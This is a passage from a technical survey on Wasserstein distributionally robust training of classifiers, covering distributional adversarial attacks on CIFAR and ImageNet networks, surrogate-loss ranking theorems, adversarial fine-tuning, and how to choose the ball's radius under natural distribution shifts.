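If the budget $\delta$ is too small to move all of the nearest correctly classified input's probability mass to the decision boundary, the formula for order 1 gives a worst-case error equal to the ordinary error plus $\delta$ divided by that input's distance from the boundary. Ho-Nguyen and Wright conclude that for small enough $\delta$, the most robust classifier has the largest margin among those that make the fewest errors on the data. For larger $\delta$, it maximizes the average distance over a certain share of the nearest inputs, so a single input close to the boundary matters less.

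For a linear classifier, the distance is $d_i=\max(0,m_i)/\|\theta\|_*$, where $m_i$ is the margin. Multiplying $\theta$ by a positive number does not change any prediction, so we can choose its length such that $\|\theta\|_*=\lambda$. Robust training for the error rate then amounts to minimizing

$$\delta\,\|\theta\|_*+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min\big(1,\max(0,1-m_i)\big).$$

This is the norm formula for the hinge loss, except that each example's loss is capped at 1. The cap makes the problem nonconvex, but it also limits the influence of a mislabelled example far on the wrong side of the decision boundary. In tests on data with mislabelled points, Ho-Nguyen and Wright found the capped loss more robust than the hinge loss. They also found that ordinary descent methods seemed to reach the global minimum, and they prove that it is the only stationary point for a class of spherically symmetric distributions.

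### An attack that follows the gradient

For a neural network, the distances $d_i$ are unknown and hard to find exactly. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai and colleagues instead divide the budget according to the slope of the loss.

Let $g_i$ be the dual norm of the loss gradient at image $i$, which is the most that the loss can rise per unit of distance. For a small budget, moving each image a distance $t_i$ in its best direction raises the average loss by about the average of $g_it_i$. With a ball of order 2, the average of $t_i^2$ may not exceed $\delta^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best choice is

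$$t_i=\delta\,\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon},\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

and the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus $\delta\Upsilon$, the same kind of gradient penalty as in Gao and Chen's result for small balls. For two images with slopes 1 and 3, the moves are $0.45\delta$ and $1.34\delta$. They raise the average loss by $2.24\delta$, while moving both images by $\delta$ would raise it by only $2\delta$.

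The full attack takes many small steps of this kind. Whenever the average squared displacement exceeds the budget, it shrinks all displacements by a common factor. When the Wasserstein order is infinity, every image may move by up to $\delta$, and the method becomes ordinary PGD.

The attack needs a suitable loss. Cross-entropy is steepest for images that the network already gets wrong, so the attack would spend much of the budget on them. Another common choice is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where the logits are the scores $z$ that the network gives to the labels. With $z_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th highest score, the DLR loss of a correctly classified image is

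$$-\frac{z_y-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

This loss also keeps rising after an image is misclassified. The rectified version, ReDLR, is zero for every misclassified image, so its gradient there is also zero and the attack allocates no more budget to that image.

The next table gives average accuracies on CIFAR-10 for networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robustly trained image classifiers. The budget is 8/255 when distance is the largest change to any pixel, and 0.5 when it is Euclidean length.

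| Attack | Order | Pixel distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Infinity | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Gradient attack with cross-entropy | 2 | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Gradient attack with DLR | 2 | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Gradient attack with ReDLR | 2 | 45.46% | 61.69% |

The ball of order 2 contains the ball of order infinity, so a perfect attack of order 2 could not leave accuracy higher than AutoAttack does. The accuracies of 61.32% and 79.00% therefore indicate a poor search rather than robust networks.

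Networks differ in how much more accuracy they lose at order 2 than at order infinity. Under a pixel budget of 8/255, one network's accuracy falls from 66.11% at order infinity to 59.34% at order 2, and another's falls from 51.56% to 29.66%.

The same first-order formula gives a quick estimate of robust accuracy. Let $A_\delta$ be the accuracy under attack, $V_\delta$ the worst-case average loss, and $W_0$ the average loss on the images that the network gets wrong without an attack. A new error typically raises the loss from the level of correct images to that of errors, so the rise in average loss limits the number of new errors:

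$$\frac{A_\delta}{A_0}\ \ge\ \frac{W_0-V_\delta}{W_0-V_0}\quad\text{approximately, for small }\delta.$$

When $V_0+\delta\Upsilon$ replaces $V_\delta$, computing the estimate and a matching upper bound takes about half a second for 100 images on a medium-sized network, while AutoAttack takes 401 seconds. But at a radius of 8/255, the supposed lower bound exceeded the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks, because the linear formula underestimates the loss at that distance. Unlike Sinha and colleagues' certificate, the estimate therefore gives no guarantee at a given positive radius.

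### Finding error points, then allocating mass

The gradient attack moves each image's probability mass as a whole, and it favours images with a steep loss over those closest to an error. If the loss had the same slope at all four inputs in the knapsack example, a single step with the full order-2 budget would move each input by 0.1 and cause an error of 0.25, although 0.4375 is possible. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) splits the attack into two stages so that the second solves the knapsack problem exactly.

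The first stage looks for nearby errors. For each correctly classified image, it picks the highest-scoring wrong labels (three for CIFAR-10). For each label, it takes up to 16 steps of length $\delta/4$ in the direction that most increases that label's score relative to the correct one. Once the network makes an error, the search halves the last step eight times to find a point just across the boundary. It keeps the nearest misclassified point it finds.

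The second stage decides how much mass to move from each image to its error point and how much to leave in place. This is a linear program with a single budget constraint. When the objective is the number of errors, it is the knapsack problem with the distances found by the search instead of the true distances. The first stage can also use the output of other attacks, in which case the linear program may have several candidate points to choose from for each image's mass.

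In the 2026 version of their paper, Le and colleagues tested 18 networks, ten trained on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 and four on ImageNet, which contains larger photographs. They measured distance by the largest change to any pixel, with $\delta=8/255$ for the CIFAR data sets and $4/255$ for ImageNet. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any tested attack for four of the networks.

| Network | No attack | Order infinity | Order 2 | Order 1 |
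|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.82% | 42.57% | 28.53% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the figure at order infinity comes from AutoAttack and the other two from the search for nearby errors. The accuracy of 12.89% allows single images to move up to four times as far as the usual limit of 8/255, so it does not mean that changes within that limit fool the network on 87% of the images. At order 1 the attack turns 71.7% of the images into new errors. The budget averages 8/255 per image over the whole test set, so these images move on average by at most $(8/0.717)/255\approx11.2/255$. Many correctly classified images therefore have errors only slightly beyond the usual limit, and a test at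 order infinity counts all of these images as safe.

These accuracies are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. The attack produces a distribution inside the ball, so the worst distribution in the ball lowers accuracy at least as much. The second stage is optimal for the given candidates, but the first stage may miss the nearest error. If the first stage found distance 0.4 instead of 0.2 for the second input in the knapsack example, the computed error for order 1 would be 0.4375 instead of 0.5625. For some images, the first stage may find no error within its 16 steps.

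At order 2, the search for nearby errors gave the lowest accuracy on all 18 networks, though it tied with the other attacks on one network without robust training, where they all reduced accuracy to zero. Average accuracy under this search was 29.52% on CIFAR-10, 9.08% on CIFAR-100 and 17.71% on ImageNet. These averages were 4 to 7 percentage points lower than those under the strongest of the four other searches that Le and colleagues ran on every network. At order 1, the search also gave the lowest average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 an attack that minimizes the margin gave a slightly lower average, 2.43% compared with 2.80%.

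AutoAttack is strongest at order infinity but not at finite orders. With its output as candidates, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 still had 34.96% accuracy at order 2, and the run took 104 minutes instead of 4. At order infinity, an attack only has to find an error within $\delta$ of each image, and the exact distance doesn't matter. At finite orders, the images share a distance budget, so moving one image less leaves more for the others. For the same reason, halving the path from the original image to the error point lowered the average accuracies under the rival attacks by 3 to 20 points at orders 1 and 2, but by at most 2 points at order infinity.

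The new method also found much lower accuracies than the 2023 gradient attack. On the ten CIFAR-10 networks, the gradient attack left an average accuracy of 45.56% at order 2, 16 points higher than the new method did. Better allocation of mass explains only part of this difference. When the second stage used the gradient attack's output for the ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 46.71% to 31.42%, but this version also had candidates from an attack with four times the budget and points refined by halving. The published search also has no step that keeps pixel values within their valid range, so unless the code adds one, some of its error points may not be valid images.

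The order of the Wasserstein ball may change which network looks more robust. On CIFAR-10, one WideResNet-70-16 has 70.84% accuracy at order infinity and 38.32% at order 2, while a smaller WideResNet-28-10 has 65.84% and 40.76%. All four numbers are upper bounds, so a better attack could still reverse the ranking at order 2.

### When a lower loss means more errors

The second stage can count errors directly because it needs no gradient, but training needs a surrogate loss. Le and colleagues ask when the worst-case surrogate loss ranks classifiers in the same order as the worst-case error. Their first theorem says that the two rankings agree for every empirical reference distribution, every positive radius and every pair of classifiers if and only if the loss has the form

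$$\ell=b_y+a\cdot\mathbf 1\{\text{error}\},\qquad a>0.$$

The constant $b_y$ may depend on the label, but mass never changes its label, so this term is the same for all classifiers. The theorem holds for balls of every order.

Only the count of errors, or a rescaled version of it, always gives a lower loss to the classifier with fewer errors. Cross-entropy can fail to do so even with two classes. Suppose one classifier gives the correct label a score lead of 5 on 90% of the data and is wrong by 0.1 on the rest, while another is right everywhere by 0.1. The first makes more errors, but its average loss is 0.08, compared with 0.64 for the second. Small adversarial perturbations don't change this result if the data points are far apart and the scores stay constant around each of them. The same problem can occur with any loss that distinguishes between two correct predictions, because a large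 gain on many examples can outweigh a few errors. A loss that distinguishes between two errors, or has a different gap between correct and wrong predictions for different labels, fails for similar reasons.

The second theorem shows that, for cross-entropy, the hinge loss, DLR and many other losses, there are cases at every positive radius in which a classifier with robust error arbitrarily close to 1 has a lower worst-case loss than a classifier with robust error 0.

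The construction for order 1 needs only one data point and two classes. Let $\delta=0.1$. Classifier A gives the correct label a lead of 10 everywhere except at one input, at distance $0.1/0.99\approx0.101$ from the data point, where the scores tie, which counts as an error. The adversary can move 99% of the mass to that input. Classifier B gives the correct label a lead of 0.01 everywhere, so no move causes an error.

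| Classifier | Worst-case error | Worst-case cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | $0.99\cdot\log2\approx0.686$ |
| B | 0 | $\log(1+e^{-0.01})\approx0.688$ |

The reversal is possible because cross-entropy is almost the same on either side of the boundary. Close to it, the loss is just below $\log2$ for a correct prediction and just above $\log2$ for a wrong one. Classifier B has a loss close to $\log2$ on all the mass, while classifier A does on only 99% of it. A continuous score with a narrow enough dip would have nearly the same effect as the isolated error point.

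If A and B were the only classifiers available, robust training with cross-entropy would choose A. A surrogate-optimal classifier can therefore have a much higher robust error than another in the same set. The theorem compares pairs of classifiers and does not show that the minimizer of the worst-case loss is bad, which is the separate question of consistency. With all measurable classifiers available, training would increase the lead everywhere, and both the loss and the error would go to zero. But a network of limited size cannot make every lead large. Le and colleagues cite a similar 2012 result for ordinary error, which shows that a linear classifier that minimizes a convex surrogate can be almost always wrong even when another linear classifier is almost always right.

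The bound used earlier with Sinha and colleagues' certificate still guarantees a robust error of at most about 10% when the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.07. An almost total reversal like that of A and B requires both worst-case losses to be close to $\log 2$ or higher.

Le and colleagues also looked for disagreements between trained networks by comparing the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight others on the original test set and the error points from their search. One of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at orders 1, 2 and infinity, an example of the first theorem's mild kind of disagreement. However, they computed both worst cases over the same candidate points, most of which lie just across the decision boundary. An adversary trying to raise cross-entropy would push images farther into the wrong region, so the ranking by true worst-case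 cross-entropy could differ.

The extreme disagreement appears only in a second comparison, where the reference distribution is a single unmodified image that Le and colleagues selected separately for each pair of trained networks. One network misclassifies the image, and the other correctly classifies both the image and all its candidate points, yet the first has the lower cross-entropy. This is easier with ten classes than with two. A network that splits its probability almost evenly between "cat" and "dog" and slightly favors the wrong one has a loss just above 0.69, while a network that spreads its probability almost evenly over all ten labels and slightly favors the right one has a loss of nearly $\log 10\approx2.30$. The pairs show that such reversals can occur on selected images, but not that they occur on average over a test set or that robust training with cross-entropy usually produces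 fragile networks. They are a reason to compare finished networks by robust error rather than robust loss.

### Fine-tuning against distributional attacks

In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) turned the gradient attack into a training method. They start from TRADES and replace its per-image perturbation limit with a $W_2$ ball. The attack uses ReDLR to decide where to move the images, and the network then trains on the moved images with cross-entropy. ReDLR would not work as the training loss because it is flat on misclassified images, so it gives the network no gradient for correcting its errors.

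A shared budget is awkward for training in batches, since $\Upsilon$ depends on the gradients of all the images and changes with every update. Bai and colleagues therefore estimate $\Upsilon$ from a random tenth of the training set before each update. They give each batch the budget $\delta\,\Upsilon_B/\Upsilon$, where $\Upsilon_B$ is the value computed on that batch, so images in batches with steeper losses can move farther. On the networks before fine-tuning, accuracy under this approximate attack was up to 7 points higher than under the attack with one budget for all the images.

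They took five pretrained robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, added a little noise to all the weights or reset the last layer, and trained for at most 20 more epochs (passes over the data) with $\delta=8/255$. This additional training used only original CIFAR-10 images, even for the three networks that were originally trained with extra data. The table shows each network's accuracy before and after the additional training, using its best configuration.

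| Data for the first training | No attack | Order infinity | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (original TRADES network) | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| CIFAR-10 only (2024 network) | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Extra photographs | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| 20 million synthetic images (first network) | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
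| 20 million synthetic images (second network) | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Accuracy at order 2 rises for all five networks, by 7.5 and 9.7 points for the two trained only on CIFAR-10 and by 1.2 to 4.9 points for the others. At order infinity, the first two improve but the other three lose 1.4 to 3.1 points. Accuracy without an attack falls for all five. The network trained on extra photographs gains 1.15 points at order 2 but loses more than three points both at order infinity and without an attack. Bai and colleagues attribute the losses at order infinity to fine-tuning without the extra data. They suggest training from scratch on a combination of both kinds of attack, which would take far more computation.

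The results also depended on which layers were retrained. For the original TRADES network, retraining all the layers improved accuracy at order 2, but retraining only the last layer lowered it to between 38% and 42%. For the two networks trained with synthetic data, retraining only the last layer worked best. Their earlier layers had learned features from millions of images, and 20 epochs on a much smaller set may have damaged those features.

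Part of the gain for the first two networks may come from more training, since their accuracy also rose at order infinity. A comparison with ordinary TRADES fine-tuning for the same number of epochs would separate the two effects.

The choice of attack is a bigger problem. Bai and colleagues tested the networks with a 20-step version of the gradient attack they had used in training, and a network can learn to resist one attack without its errors moving any farther from the original data. On the original versions of the two networks, the gradient attack left accuracies of 53.16% and 52.14% at order 2. Le and colleagues later tested those versions with synthetic data and brought the accuracies down to 35.17% and 34.73%. The gradient attack had therefore missed errors worth 17 to 18 points of accuracy, while fine-tuning gained only 4 to 5 points. How much of that gain is real will remain unclear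 until someone runs Le and colleagues' test on the fine-tuned networks.

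## The size of the ball and the shifts it covers

The attacks on image classifiers used a radius of 8/255, which comes from earlier work on perturbations that are hard to see. Other uses of the ball need a different justification for the radius. Statistical theory can set it if the ball is meant to cover estimation error, and the radius then shrinks as the data set grows. The training data alone cannot determine how large the radius must be to cover a change in the population after training.

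### Covering the population

Let $P$ now be the population distribution and $\hat P_n$ the empirical distribution of $n$ independent training examples. If the ball around $\hat P_n$ contains $P$, the worst-case loss over the ball is at least the loss on the population. This holds for every classifier at once, including the one that training selects. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore make the ball of order 1 large enough to contain $P$ with probability at least $1-\beta$. They assume that $P$ has light tails, meaning that $e^{\|x\|^a}$ has a finite average for some $a>1$, which is always true for bounded inputs. In $d\ge3$ dimensions and for large enough $n$, the radius is

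$$\delta_n=\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/d},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and the tails but not on $n$.

Since the radius falls as $n^{-1/d}$, halving it takes $2^d$ times as many examples. In 10 dimensions that is 1,024 times as many. For an image of 8 by 8 pixels it is $2^{64}$, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$.

A better proof could not remove this problem. Suppose $P$ is uniform on a cube of side 1, and measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate. The points within $r$ of one sample fill a cube of side $2r$ at most, so no more than $n(2r)^d$ of the mass lies within $r$ of any sample. Turning $P$ into $\hat P_n$ means moving all the mass to samples, and averaging the distances gives

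$$W_1(P,\hat P_n)\ \ge\ \frac{d}{2(d+1)}\,n^{-1/d}.$$

For $d=10$, the bound is 0.228 with 1,000 samples and 0.114 with 1,024,000. For $d=784$, it is 0.492 with 60,000 samples, only slightly below the 0.499 given by a single sample at the centre of the cube. Real images fill much less of the cube, so their effective dimension is lower, but it may still be far too high for a useful radius.

When labels are fixed, the covering argument also fails because every distribution in the ball has the same class proportions as the sample. With two equally likely classes and 1,000 examples, the sample has exactly 500 of each only 2.5% of the time. Otherwise $P$ is infinitely far from $\hat P_n$, so no ball of finite radius contains it. Setting a finite distance between labels solves this, and so does covering each class separately.

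Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider the formula too conservative in practice because its constants are larger than necessary, it does not depend on the particular data set, and the worst-case loss can still be a valid bound when $P$ lies outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping. In cross-validation, one trains at several radii on part of the data and keeps the radius that gives the lowest loss on the rest.

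### Bounding the loss instead

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* also points out that the ball doesn't have to contain $P$ to give a bound on the loss. The distance between $P$ and $\hat P_n$ includes many small differences that don't affect the classifiers under consideration.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy look for the smallest radius at which the ball contains at least one distribution with the same optimal classifier as $P$, as Gao (2020) explains in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The ball need not contain $P$ itself. Estimating a mean with squared loss is a simple case. The optimal guess for $P$ is its mean $\mu$, so the ball only needs to contain some distribution with mean $\mu$. Shifting every sample by the difference between $\mu$ and the sample mean produces one, and no other is closer to the empirical distribution.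 For 1,000 samples from the 10-dimensional cube, the typical Euclidean length of this shift is 0.029, an eighth of the lower bound on the covering radius. The length falls as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes only four times the data.

Their general result gives the same rate, but only in the limit of large $n$ with the dimension held fixed. Gao proves a version for finite samples. For orders between 1 and 2 and a radius $\delta_n$ of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability

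$$\mathbb{E}_P\,\ell\ \le\ \sup_{Q:\ W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\delta_n}\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell\;+\;\epsilon_n$$

for all $\theta$ at once, where $\epsilon_n$ is of order $1/n$, again up to logarithms.

For a linear classifier, the radius can shrink with $n$ at a rate that does not depend on the input dimension, because the loss depends on an example only through the margin. For fixed $\theta$, it is enough to cover the one-dimensional distribution of margins, whose empirical version converges at the rate $n^{-1/2}$. Extending the bound to all $\theta$ adds a factor for the complexity of the family. Gao's argument for general losses uses the variation of the loss, measured by its Lipschitz constant for order 1 and the root mean square of its gradient norm for order 2. The less the loss varies with the input, the less its sample average can differ from its population average. With a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$,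 the worst-case loss adds just enough of this variation to the training loss to cover the difference.

Gao's theorem needs conditions on the tails of $P$ and on the losses. The link to the gradient norm also requires a gradient that changes at a bounded rate, which ReLU networks don't have.

### Guarantees at a fixed radius

Ignoring constants, a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ is about 0.01 for 10,000 examples. It shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, but an attacker's budget does not shrink when the defender collects more data. For adversarial training, a more useful question is whether robust training on the sample comes close to robust training on the population at the same fixed budget.

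Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, bound this difference. Let $V(P)$ be the min-max value around $P$ for a fixed budget, and suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and $b$. Then

$$\Pr\big(|V(P)-V(\hat P_n)|\ge 2D_n+\varepsilon\big)\ \le\ 2\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/b^2},$$

where $D_n$ measures the complexity of the set of losses and falls as $n^{-1/2}$ under suitable conditions. They also prove that the classifier trained on the sample is nearly optimal for the robust problem on the population.

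Earlier guarantees for adversarial training covered only Wasserstein distances. The new guarantee also covers a hard limit on each perturbation and soft versions of that limit, which allow larger perturbations but penalize them. It applies to TRADES and MART if the unperturbed input is treated as part of the label. The new bound does not depend on the radius, whereas an earlier bound for the Wasserstein distance of order 2 has an error term that grows tenfold when the radius shrinks to a tenth.

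The assumptions are fairly strong. One Lipschitz constant must hold for the losses of all classifiers in the family, and every permitted move must have a bounded transport cost. Cross-entropy is unbounded, so it satisfies $\ell\le b$ only if the scores are bounded. The complexity term $D_n$ is the larger obstacle for deep networks. For a family with $k$ parameters, the usual estimates of $D_n$ are proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$, with a large constant. With more parameters than training examples, $2D_n$ exceeds $b$, so the guarantee adds nothing to the assumption that $\ell\le b$.

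Birrell and Shen also cover a ball that combines transport with reweighting. Its divergence is

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\inf_{R}\big\{D_f(R\,\|\,P)+C(R,Q)\big\},$$

where $C$ is the transport cost. The adversary first reweights $P$ into an intermediate distribution $R$ and then moves the mass of $R$ to obtain $Q$. Reweighting can change the class proportions even when transport cannot change a label. If a disease goes from 1% to 3% of cases, for instance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only 0.013. Their theorem for this ball requires finitely many labels, each with positive probability. It also requires that the adversary can move an input anywhere at a finite cost, which rules out the hard limit.

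### Choosing a radius for a later shift

If the population changes from $P$ to another distribution $Q$ after training, collecting more examples from $P$ does not help estimate how far $Q$ will be from $P$. Cross-validation doesn't help either, because the held-out examples also come from $P$. It selects the radius that works best without a shift.

In high dimensions, sampling error makes it hard to measure the shift from a sample of new inputs. The Wasserstein distance between two independent sets of 1,000 points from the 10-dimensional cube averages at least 0.228, although both sets come from the same distribution.

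A better way to choose the radius is to use shifts that have already happened. A hospital can train on one year's scans and choose the radius that works best on the next year's. This assumes that the next shift will resemble the last one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, found that robust methods improved markedly when tuned with labelled data from the new population. Ordinary tree ensembles improved too, so the benefit is not specific to robust training.

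Too large a radius can make a classifier useless. For the two normal classes with means $-1$ and $1$, training a linear classifier with the logistic loss and a ball of order 1 minimizes the average loss plus $\delta|\theta|$. As $\theta$ increases from 0, the average loss initially falls with slope $\tfrac12$ and the penalty rises with slope $\delta$. For $\delta\ge0.5$, the best choice is $\theta=0$, which ignores the input. If each perturbation is instead limited to 0.5 (a ball of order $\infty$), the sign of $x$ still has a robust error of only 0.309, so a radius that is reasonable for one order can be far too large for another.

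Even a well-chosen ball can hurt performance if no shift occurs. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports a simulation of choosing sites for an experiment, in which Wasserstein DRO was given the correct size of the shift. It performed well whenever there was a shift but did worse than another method when there was none.

### What distance in pixels leaves out

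Suppose a new scanner darkens every pixel of a 28-by-28 image by 0.1. The Euclidean length of this change is $0.1\cdot28=2.8$. Blacking out eight white pixels has a length of $\sqrt8$, or about 2.8, and could open a loop of an 8 and turn it into a 3. A ball slightly larger than the scanner change requires therefore also contains a change that alters the digit. Measuring by the largest change to any pixel separates the two cases, with lengths of 0.1 and 1, but shifting a sharp black-and-white image sideways by one pixel then also has length 1, the maximum, even though the digit stays the same.

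Natural shifts also rarely point in the direction that hurts the classifier most. For a linear classifier on 784 pixels, a shift in a random direction typically changes the score by only about $1/28$ as much as the worst shift of the same length. Robust training may therefore give up accuracy to protect against distributions much worse than any that will occur.

Changes in the relation between inputs and labels are harder to express. If the adversary cannot change labels, it can alter the mixture of labels at a point only by moving examples to or from that point.

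Suppose half of the inputs are at 0 and half at 10, with equal numbers of both labels at each point. Later, all inputs at 0 have label $-1$ and all inputs at 10 have label $+1$. If transport cannot change labels, a quarter of the mass must move from 0 to 10 and another quarter from 10 to 0, so the Wasserstein distance of order 1 is 5. If the points were 1,000 apart, the distance would be 500, although the labels change in the same way. If all inputs later have label $-1$ instead, the distance is infinite.

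### Evidence from natural shifts

To separate the two kinds of change, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares old and new data on the inputs that both populations share. The method splits a rise in the loss into three parts:

- the shared inputs may be harder than the old inputs as a whole;
- the relation between labels and inputs may differ on the shared inputs;
- the new population may contain inputs that are harder than the shared ones.

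Wang and colleagues used this decomposition in WhyShift, a benchmark of tables such as census and traffic records. One task is to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000, with training data from California and test data from Puerto Rico. In the talk slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong reports that the main problem in 80% of 169 pairs of training and test populations was a change in the label given the input. A ball with fixed labels is poorly suited to such changes.

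The 2023 version of WhyShift tested 22 methods in seven settings, six of them natural shifts. Its robust methods reweighted examples or groups, and none used a Wasserstein ball. They were competitive in three settings and did worse than other methods in the remaining four. The 2025 version covers 172 pairs of populations, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning mattered more than the set of distributions or its radius. Because this result is about robust methods as a group, it is only indirect evidence about Wasserstein balls.

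Namkoong also examined the worst-case distributions. Tree-based models trained on the worst-case distribution of a Kullback–Leibler ball did better in the worst of 50 states, but their overall accuracy across the states fell a lot because that distribution was unlike most of the real populations.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing ordinary and Wasserstein training for regression as the probability of a shift rises. The table gives the errors for the quadratic loss.

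| Test set | Probability of a shift | Ordinary training | Wasserstein training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 1.088 | 0.973 |
| Standard | 0.25 | 1.290 | 1.217 |
| Perturbed | 0 | 1.099 | 0.982 |
| Perturbed | 0.25 | 1.555 | 1.377 |

Wasserstein training has the lower error in every row. But its advantage is about 10% even without a shift, and on the standard test set it falls to about 5% at the highest shift probability, so much of the gain probably comes from regularization rather than protection against the shift. These shifts also seem to be artificial, like the image corruptions that Zhu and colleagues used to test their classifiers.

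### Other costs, and a price for labels

Defenders of the Wasserstein ball can reply that the fault lies in the transport cost, which the user can change. For example, the cost can measure distance between learned features, so that a darker scan is close to the original and a different digit is far away. This works only if the features remain meaningful after the shift. A network that has never seen a dark scan may map it far from the original, and the ball then fails to cover the shift.

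For tabular data, the transport cost can depend on the column. Namkoong describes a test in which a classifier trains on people under 25 and predicts the incomes of older people. The adversary may perturb only the features that differ most between the age groups. The test includes Wasserstein DRO and a related method that reweights the data according to selected features. The related method's performance varied a lot with the choice of features. Choosing them well requires some knowledge of the shift, which the worst-case approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

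The Wasserstein distance can allow label changes by assigning them a finite distance $\kappa$. In the example with inputs at 0 and 10, setting $\kappa = 1$ reduces the Wasserstein distance from 5 to 0.5, and the result no longer depends on how far apart the points are. However, with the logistic loss, the adversary then flips the labels of the examples the classifier gets right most confidently. A real change may affect quite different people. For example, Wang and colleagues compared California with Puerto Rico and found large differences among college-educated people in business and educational jobs.

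They suspected that language was the reason, since these jobs need communication skills and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The original data did not record how well a person speaks English. Adding this feature significantly improved the accuracy of all 22 methods on test data from Puerto Rico, but brought no significant improvement on data from South Dakota.
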